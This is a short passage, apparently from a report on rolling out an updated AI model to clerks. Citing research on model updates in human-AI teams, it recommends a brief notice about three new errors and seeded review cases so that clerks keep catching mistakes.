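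Clerks need a separate notice about what has changed, even if the new model is more accurate. *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a second 2019 paper by Bansal and colleagues, found that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the people who work with it perform worse, if the AI starts to fail on cases where they have learned to trust it. The three new errors on changed rules are probably such cases. A half-page notice with those three conversations would be more useful to a clerk than a revised document of 80 entries. For the first few weeks, the senior clerk could also add similar cases to the review queue to see whether her colleagues catch the errors.
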